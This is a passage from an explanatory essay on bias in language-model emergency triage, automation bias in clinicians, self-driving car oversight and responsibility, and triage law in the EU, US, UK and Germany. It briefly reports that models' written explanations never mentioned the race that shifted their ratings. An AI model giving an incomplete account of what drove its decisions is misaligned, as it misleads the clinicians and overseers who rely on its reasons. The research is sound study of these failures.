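A smaller experiment suggests how such a bias can arise. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and women of the same age in 6.7%. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared when the patient was 65.

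The models mostly diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that is linked to women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour or other growth as a possibility. Using sex to guess a diagnosis is sound medicine, but the models were wrong to let the most likely diagnosis determine the urgency. If the chance of something immediately dangerous were 10% for the man and 5% for the woman, a hospital with a 3% cutoff would want to see both that day. Thirty runs of one case show how consistently a model treats that case, but not how many patients the problem affects. In Young and Matthews's much broader set of cases, Gemini's bias against women was strongest over 65, the age at which the gap in Wong's results had disappeared.

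### Frequent visitors and difficult patients

When a pair flips, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Philip Jarrett and colleagues avoided this problem by using patients whose outcomes they already knew. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three models did well above chance.

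The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would get worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harm in every model and at both hospitals. In the worst results, this description moved the model's choice to the wrong patient in 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

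This study has the most useful design of the group because it counts errors that could hurt someone. But if frequent visitors really are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill, a model that takes this into account will be right more often overall, and this test would record only the times it was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to add the same label to the patients who stayed well and count how often it helped.

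Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the pairs differ in medical facts as well as tone. One contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient could well be in more danger, which makes it worse if a model lowers his priority.

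*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of patient notes that gave the same facts but differed in their attitude toward the patient. For example, the patient "still has 10/10 pain" in a neutral note and "is insisting" on it in the other version. The notes covered sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, and the negative versions included sentences that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. All nine models chose less intensive care after reading the negative versions. One such sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences changed them further. It is hard to think of a medical reason why the word "insisting" should lead to a weaker drug. However, the study tested treatment decisions, such as how strong a painkiller to give, so the size of the effect on triage is unknown.

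Indirect details about patients remain in the record even when a hospital removes race and sex. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 such details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form, and concluded that hidden biases against patients persist. A nurse's irritation with a patient could influence the software in this way, and the next nurse could mistake the software's output for an independent opinion.

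### Do teams of models cancel out bias?

Some developers have several models, or several copies of one model, discuss a patient before making a triage decision. This can cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the models make in the same direction.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested teams of five copies of the same model on 120 emergency patients, again from Beth Israel Deaconess. They added "Black" or "White" to the patient's description and changed nothing else. Each copy first answered alone, then saw some of the others' answers in two rounds of discussion, and a final call to the model combined the results. They tested five models in four layouts, such as a ring in which each copy sees two neighbours' answers, and ran every combination three times.

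In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version more urgent on average, and in the other three there was no difference. The gap was small, averaging 0.044 of an ESI level, which is equivalent to moving one Black patient in 23 up a level. It ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 depending on the model and layout. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models write out their reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the gap.

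They also report that every model had some layout that amplified its bias, but the evidence for that is weak. The layout can't have had any effect before discussion began, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts. Chance alone evidently produces differences as large as those attributed to the layouts. On average, the teams left the bias more or less unchanged, with a gap of 0.044 both before and after discussion across all 20 combinations.

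### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Young and Matthews told their models to consider only clinical severity and ignore demographics. This reduced Gemini's bias against women but did not change DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to neutral, but with the instruction it flipped 38.1% of pairs and rated men less urgent in a net 42 pairs per 1,000. This bias was about as large as DeepSeek's, but in the opposite direction.

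Instructions worked no better in teams. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the final step, the gap changed by at most 0.02 of a level and sometimes widened. Hiding the patient's race from the final step didn't help either, because the members' ratings already reflected it. Warning every member about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The warning may draw attention to race, but nobody has shown why the gap widened.

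Results conflict on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces bias. Lee and colleagues found that it usually did. In GPT-4o-mini, for instance, the gap between the most and least favoured groups shrank from 0.66 of a level to about 0.23. In Young and Matthews's tests, however, reasoning raised the flip rate in four of the five models. The fifth, Gemini, put 93% of patients at level 1, which treated both sexes fairly but made its ratings useless for triage. Young and Matthews suspect that a model asked to list risk factors treats each one as a reason to rate the patient as more urgent.

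The findings conflict partly because Lee and colleagues compared group averages, in which random changes cancel out, while a flip rate counts every change. This can't fully explain the conflict, because DeepSeek's net bias against women also roughly doubled, from 44 to 86 pairs per 1,000. Huang and colleagues found that extra reasoning partly reduced the effect of stigmatising language. Asking the models to rewrite the notes neutrally first worked less well, apparently because they often failed to identify the stigma that was influencing them.

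Removing personal details from the model's input is more dependable. When Young and Matthews removed name, sex and age, DeepSeek no longer favoured men, but its exact agreement with the nurses fell from 36.4% to 31.5%. Age matters in triage, as the older patients in Nguyen's study showed, but when Young and Matthews left it in, some of the bias remained.

Wang and colleagues propose showing each of the five team members a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled. The final step uses their answers and the unlabelled text. When all members could see each other's answers, the gap after discussion between those who saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in ordinary teams. This figure measures only agreement within the team. The method treats patients fairly because each one goes through the same five versions, so the decision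 can't depend on the patient's actual race.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the race label before anyone reads the case achieves the same thing with similar accuracy. They think their method could still help when other details suggest a patient's race, but in their cases a single word indicated it.

A hospital could also run each patient's case through the model twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and use the more urgent answer. With DeepSeek, this would raise the urgency rating of about 82 of every 1,000 women and 38 of every 1,000 men. This method keeps the patient's age, guarantees equal treatment of men and women, and errs on the side of caution. But it would lengthen the urgent queue, and by much more with a model as erratic as Nemotron.

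### Equal treatment isn't enough

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health advises people at home, without a nurse to check its advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), researchers compared its advice with doctors' judgements on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The patient's demographic details made no statistically significant difference. But ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in about half of the emergencies. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency and worst at the extremes of the scale.

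Nurses using the ESI under-triage between a fifth and a third of critically ill patients. This range isn't strictly comparable with the product's figure, because researchers wrote the product's test cases and real emergencies may be easier or harder to recognise. Even so, the product would have scored well on a swap test.

The hospital-style tests showed a similar underuse of the most urgent level. Young and Matthews deliberately included many of the sickest patients, so nurses had rated 16.8% of their sample level 1. Gemini rated 1.6% level 1, and it rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients level 2. This underrating would delay care for far more critically ill women than Gemini's sex bias would.

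Lee and colleagues had more success when they showed GPT-4o examples of 40 similar past patients, with the levels nurses had given them. On the Boston records, its under-triage rate fell from 31.8% to 14.3%, while its over-triage rate rose from 11.4% to 18.4%. The nurses' levels were both the examples given to the model and the standard for judging its answers, so this method would copy the nurses' biases along with their skill.

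### Why the studies disagree

Women did worse than men with DeepSeek, better with the two Claude 3 models that Lee and colleagues tested, and about the same in the final decisions of Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 teams. The choice of model explains much of this variation. Young and Matthews gave five models the same patients and prompt, and even the direction of the bias varied between models. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and a hospital would need to repeat the test after every update.

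The studies also used different cases. A model generated Omar's first 500 cases, and Wong used only one case. Lee, Young and Wang all drew cases from the same Boston hospital, and some of Jarrett's came from there too. Agreement among those studies therefore doesn't show that their findings hold for different kinds of patients.

Small differences in wording also matter. Wang and colleagues put "Black" in the opening phrase, where it is prominent, whereas Young and Matthews changed a name and one word in a form. Asking a model for a triage level also differs from asking which of two patients should go first, because a slight shift towards urgency changes the second answer only if the two patients were similarly urgent to begin with.

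The seemingly contradictory findings on race may be compatible. Omar and Wang found that models rate Black patients as slightly more urgent, while Jarrett found that adding a patient's race did no consistent harm. But Jarrett's team added race to the description of the patient who was going to deteriorate. If the word "Black" made a model rate that patient as more urgent, the rating would have been closer to the right answer, so the test would not have counted the change as harm.

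### Is extra urgency a harm?

In the Californian hospitals, nurses were more likely to under-triage Black patients than White ones. Wang and colleagues argue against correcting for this with a model that has a slight bias in the opposite direction, because care should depend on what patients need, not who they are. They also argue that over-triage uses up scarce staff and exposes people to unnecessary tests and admissions.

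A swap test, which changes only a demographic detail such as the patient's race, assumes that both versions of the patient have the same needs, but sometimes they don't. Pulse oximeters miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients. A model that gave a Black patient with a reading of 94% higher priority than a white patient with the same reading would therefore be right, but the swap test would mark it as biased.

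No evidence suggests that the models lean this way for such a good reason. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency for Hispanic and Asian patients, and GPT-4o-mini favoured Native Hawaiian women most. Lee and colleagues suspect that the tendency is a side effect of training models to avoid offensive answers. A correction that ignores the cause of the original error will mostly miss the patients it should help. If nurses under-triage a Black woman with a heart attack, software that moves up a Black man with a sprained wrist does not help her and may put him ahead of her.

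More care does not always benefit the patient. A homeless man who comes in with a broken arm and gets a psychiatric assessment receives more attention than other patients, but largely because of a stereotype.

The same shift in priority can correct mistakes for some patients and harm others, and its average size doesn't show how many are in each group. Hospitals could find out by running a model on past visits, with and without the patient's race, and listing everyone whose place in the queue changed. If the patients who moved up deteriorated more often than those they overtook, the shift caught emergencies that the nurses had missed; if less often, it would have delayed sicker patients.

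## Human oversight, responsibility and the law

If a language model gives a woman with chest pain too low a priority, the triage nurse can overrule it. Companies and regulators often present this power to overrule as the safeguard against mistaken or biased software, but it protects the patient only if the nurse notices the mistake in time. If she usually doesn't, her main role may be to take the blame for the software's mistakes.

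### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. A nurse who doesn't recheck a pale, sweating man because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission.

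*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These figures show how strongly people can defer to a tool, but not how often real tools mislead them, because few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time.

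Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. If the other three cases were unaffected, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

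Advice can do more good than harm even when some of it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Developers add sources so that people can check a model's answers, but here plausible sources apparently led doctors to drop their own correct answers.

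An average gain like this can also hide a loss for one group. In the study, doctors switched to the model's answer in 64% of cases where only the model was right, and in 35% of cases where only the doctor was right. Suppose that among 1,000 white patients there are 100 cases where only the model is right and 30 where only the doctor is. At those rates, the advice adds about 54 correct decisions. If the numbers for 1,000 Black patients are 40 and 100, the advice leads to about 10 fewer correct decisions. Accuracy still rises overall, so a hospital that checked only the total would think the tool had helped everyone.

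### Does biased advice make people biased?

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on AI advice with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, then chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. Without AI, neither made a significant difference to the decisions. When clinicians received recommendations from a biased model on what to do, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call them for about 40% of Black men.

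The bias disappeared when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision open. Adam and colleagues recommend presenting advice this way, but doctors in a newer study did better with a direct recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 intensive care doctors hard cases and a model that was often wrong about them. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. The rate was 42.9% for doctors who saw only a list of treatments to avoid and 47.1% for doctors without AI.

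The doctors given a single recommendation often adjusted it, for instance by giving slightly more fluid, and they did so more when the advice was poor. A few said that disagreeing with the model had made them think harder about the patient. But they picked the exact treatment the model recommended far more often than unaided doctors (27% against 8%), and about as often when the recommendation was bad as when it was good.

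The two studies may differ because a doctor can adjust a dose by small amounts, while the decision to send the police is yes or no. Triage levels fall somewhere in between. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that American emergency departments use. It shows the nurse a recommended level from 1 to 5 with reasons, and she may choose another. This recommendation is closer to the hotline model's instruction than to its flag. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small pilot study with mostly nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones.

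AI advice doesn't always add bias. In the randomised trial *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and then reconsidered their decisions with advice from GPT-4. The advice made their decisions more accurate for both patients without widening the gap between the two patients. Bias in decisions that people make with a model's help therefore depends a lot on whether the model is biased.

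### Making mistakes easier to catch

The surest way to reduce automation bias is to give people wrong advice less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 trial, the AI model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists became less accurate after seeing its answer in only 32. A less accurate tool does more damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. They reversed their judgement to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those reversals replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is worrying for triage.

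Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, and half the cases contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. This is promising, but the other models can only catch mistakes they don't share. In Wong's headache test, models from three different companies all treated young women as less urgent than young men, so a panel of those models might have given those answers a green light.

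### Taking over a car

A nurse usually has at least a minute to question a triage level, but someone in a self-driving car may have only a second to notice an alert, look up, work out what is happening, and steer or brake. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone. At 43 mph, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, a car covers more than 50 metres in that time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

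In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task leaves the human to monitor it, although even motivated people can't stay attentive to a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Telling them to pay attention doesn't fix this, and better automation makes it harder to stay alert because there is less to see. The operator also gets less practice at the task, and then has to perform it when conditions are at their worst.

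A human can still prevent crashes by watching the road continuously, as a test driver is paid to do, but can't be relied on to respond to a last-second alarm. Uber's software alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. By contrast, UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. During that time, the car must still handle emergencies.

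Remote staff face the same limit. They can help decide whether a stationary robotaxi should go around a lorry, but the Cruise car in San Francisco was already dragging a woman when its remote staff connected.

### Is anyone responsible?

If the human on board couldn't have prevented a crash, the company may not be responsible either. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can end up following rules that nobody wrote and that its makers can't foresee. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to be responsible, so Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

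Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers didn't choose the target and may have warned that the system could make mistakes. The commanding officer ordered the mission but couldn't control whom the aircraft would attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

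The argument is weaker for today's cars. A company that releases driving software can test each version first, watch how it performs and recall it. It can often predict what kinds of crashes will happen, even though it can't predict every crash. Uber, for example, could have predicted that people would cross mid-block. Someone who knowingly puts an unpredictable machine on a public road is also responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a tiger is responsible if it escapes.

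Sven Nyholm made a related reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), arguing that a self-driving car acts as part of a collaboration in which humans set the goals, supervise the car and can change its software. Responsibility then falls mainly on whoever has those powers, which for a robotaxi is the company. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that people who use self-driving cars could instead share responsibility as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all users take the same kind of risk with other people's safety and luck largely determines whose car hits someone. Sharing responsibility this way seems fair for privately owned cars but less so for robotaxi passengers, who have no control over how the company maintains or updates the car.

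The law can compensate victims without settling who deserves blame. Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. These rules help injured people, but a family may also want somebody to answer for a death. John Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap in 2016 and warned that it could lead people to punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

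In hospitals, responsibility for a triage system's decisions is usually hard to assign because so many people are involved. A vendor chooses to predict spending instead of illness, a hospital sets the cutoff, and a doctor accepts the ranking. Each can reasonably blame the others. Assigning responsibility is easier if the hospital records who made each of these choices and why.

### The moral crumple zone

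Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, blaming the nearest person protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she described how accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 focused more on the errors of the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

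The prosecution after Herzberg's death followed this pattern. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

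Vasquez shared responsibility for the crash. Uber was paying her to watch the road, but she was looking at a phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had removed the second crew member, delayed the car's braking and rarely checked the videos that could have shown operators using their phones. It relied on a person to monitor an automated system, which Bainbridge had explained people do badly. It is hard to see why only Vasquez's conduct should have led to a criminal charge.

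The same could happen in a hospital. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites a warning by Robert Ranisch and colleagues that putting humans in the loop can make clinicians, and even patients, scapegoats for the failures of opaque AI. A nurse may have to explain why she followed a bad recommendation or overrode a good one. Whether this is fair depends on whether the hospital gave her the time and information to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

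### Rules for self-driving cars

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued 20 rules in 2017, which advised the government but didn't bind manufacturers. The commission put protecting human life before protecting animals or property, and banned distinguishing between potential victims by age or other personal traits. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it said that programming cars generally to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create the risk, such as a car's passengers, must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating it.

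In 2021 Germany wrote some of this into law. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. This is consistent with Moura's concern that crash software that estimates people's health or chance of survival would put disabled people in more danger. But parliament left out the commission's rule about sacrificing uninvolved people, and it didn't say whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five.

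The ban on weighing personal traits applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, so it doesn't seem to stop a car from leaving extra room for a frail pedestrian in normal traffic. It also doesn't set the weights in the Munich team's cost function or determine how much room a cyclist should get. The law requires a human "technical supervisor" who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off remotely, but who doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

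The UK instead compares self-driving cars with human drivers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver. But the Act refers to a *level* of safety, so a company could argue that a good average safety record makes up for particular failures, much as Cruise's chief executive did after the San Francisco crash.

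The UK Act also addresses the moral crumple zone. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. This protection lasts until the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so. The company behind the driving system is responsible for how the car drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime. The government planned to bring the full legal framework into force in the second half of 2027.

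US federal rules leave the most to the manufacturer. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and companies certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. In 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several standards that assume a human driver. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. These powers led to Waymo's school bus recall, but they mostly apply after cars are on the road. No federal standard specifies how a car should divide risk between its passengers and other people.

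States license drivers and write traffic laws, which can be awkward to enforce when a car has no driver to fine. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Rules for triage software

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, hospitals must appoint qualified people to supervise each system and give them the authority and technical means to override it or switch it off. Under the Act, these people should be aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough.

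These requirements are mostly about process. A hospital could meet all of them whether it treated a missed emergency as six times as bad as a false alarm or 32 times as bad. They also don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Chen, Chu and colleagues say in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the Act's strict requirements also cover self-driving cars, but the Act leaves most of those requirements to separate EU vehicle laws.

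In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. A regulation in the Federal Register (2024) extended this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts as well as AI, so it includes the point systems used for triage in a crisis. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find tools that use the protected traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

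The focus on inputs can miss biased tools. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, so a hospital looking for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital has to suspect a problem before it can fix it. Moura wants outside experts and disabled people to audit algorithms for cars, so that the burden of proof doesn't fall on the people most affected. Auditing medical tools in the same way would help hospitals find these problems.

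The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated other parts of the regulation, which had expanded the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity, and LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the government will not enforce them. The health department announced in June 2026 that the regulation's core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026). It is less clear how actively the department will enforce the rest. The American College of Radiology noted before the 2025 deadline that officials had removed several online resources meant to help hospitals comply.

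### Germany's two triage rulings

German courts have gone furthest in asking who may decide which patient gets a scarce treatment. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a group of disabled people complained that no law protected them if intensive care beds ran out. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, agreed. According to its *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), experts had testified that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives and that unconscious stereotypes could affect their decisions. Doctors had professional guidelines against discrimination, but under the same guidelines a patient's frailty and other illnesses counted against them, and a doctor could easily confuse these with disability.

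The court held that doctors may consider only a patient's chance of surviving the current illness in the short term, so they may not rank people by how long they are expected to live. It left parliament to choose how to protect disabled people, whether by setting criteria, requiring more than one doctor to decide, or improving training. It also held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but doesn't prevent lawmakers from setting criteria for scarce treatment.

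Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that did several of these things, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes. The law made short-term survival the only criterion and told doctors to disregard age, disability and frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also forbade taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better odds. In the example of the three patients who need one ventilator, if the 45-year-old had already started treatment, doctors could not have moved the ventilator to the 70-year-old, despite the 70-year-old's higher chance of survival.

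Fourteen doctors, supported by a doctors' union, challenged the law. In an order published in November 2025, the court declared the law void because it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court didn't decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, and it rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they hadn't described specific treatment decisions.

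The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands, but it now falls mainly to Germany's 16 states. In December 2025 they were still discussing a common rule, according to the Berlin Senate's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, called for urgent action. If beds ran out in a state that hasn't passed its own law, doctors and anyone who builds software to advise them would have to rely on professional guidelines. The court found in 2021 that those guidelines weren't binding and might put disabled patients at a disadvantage.
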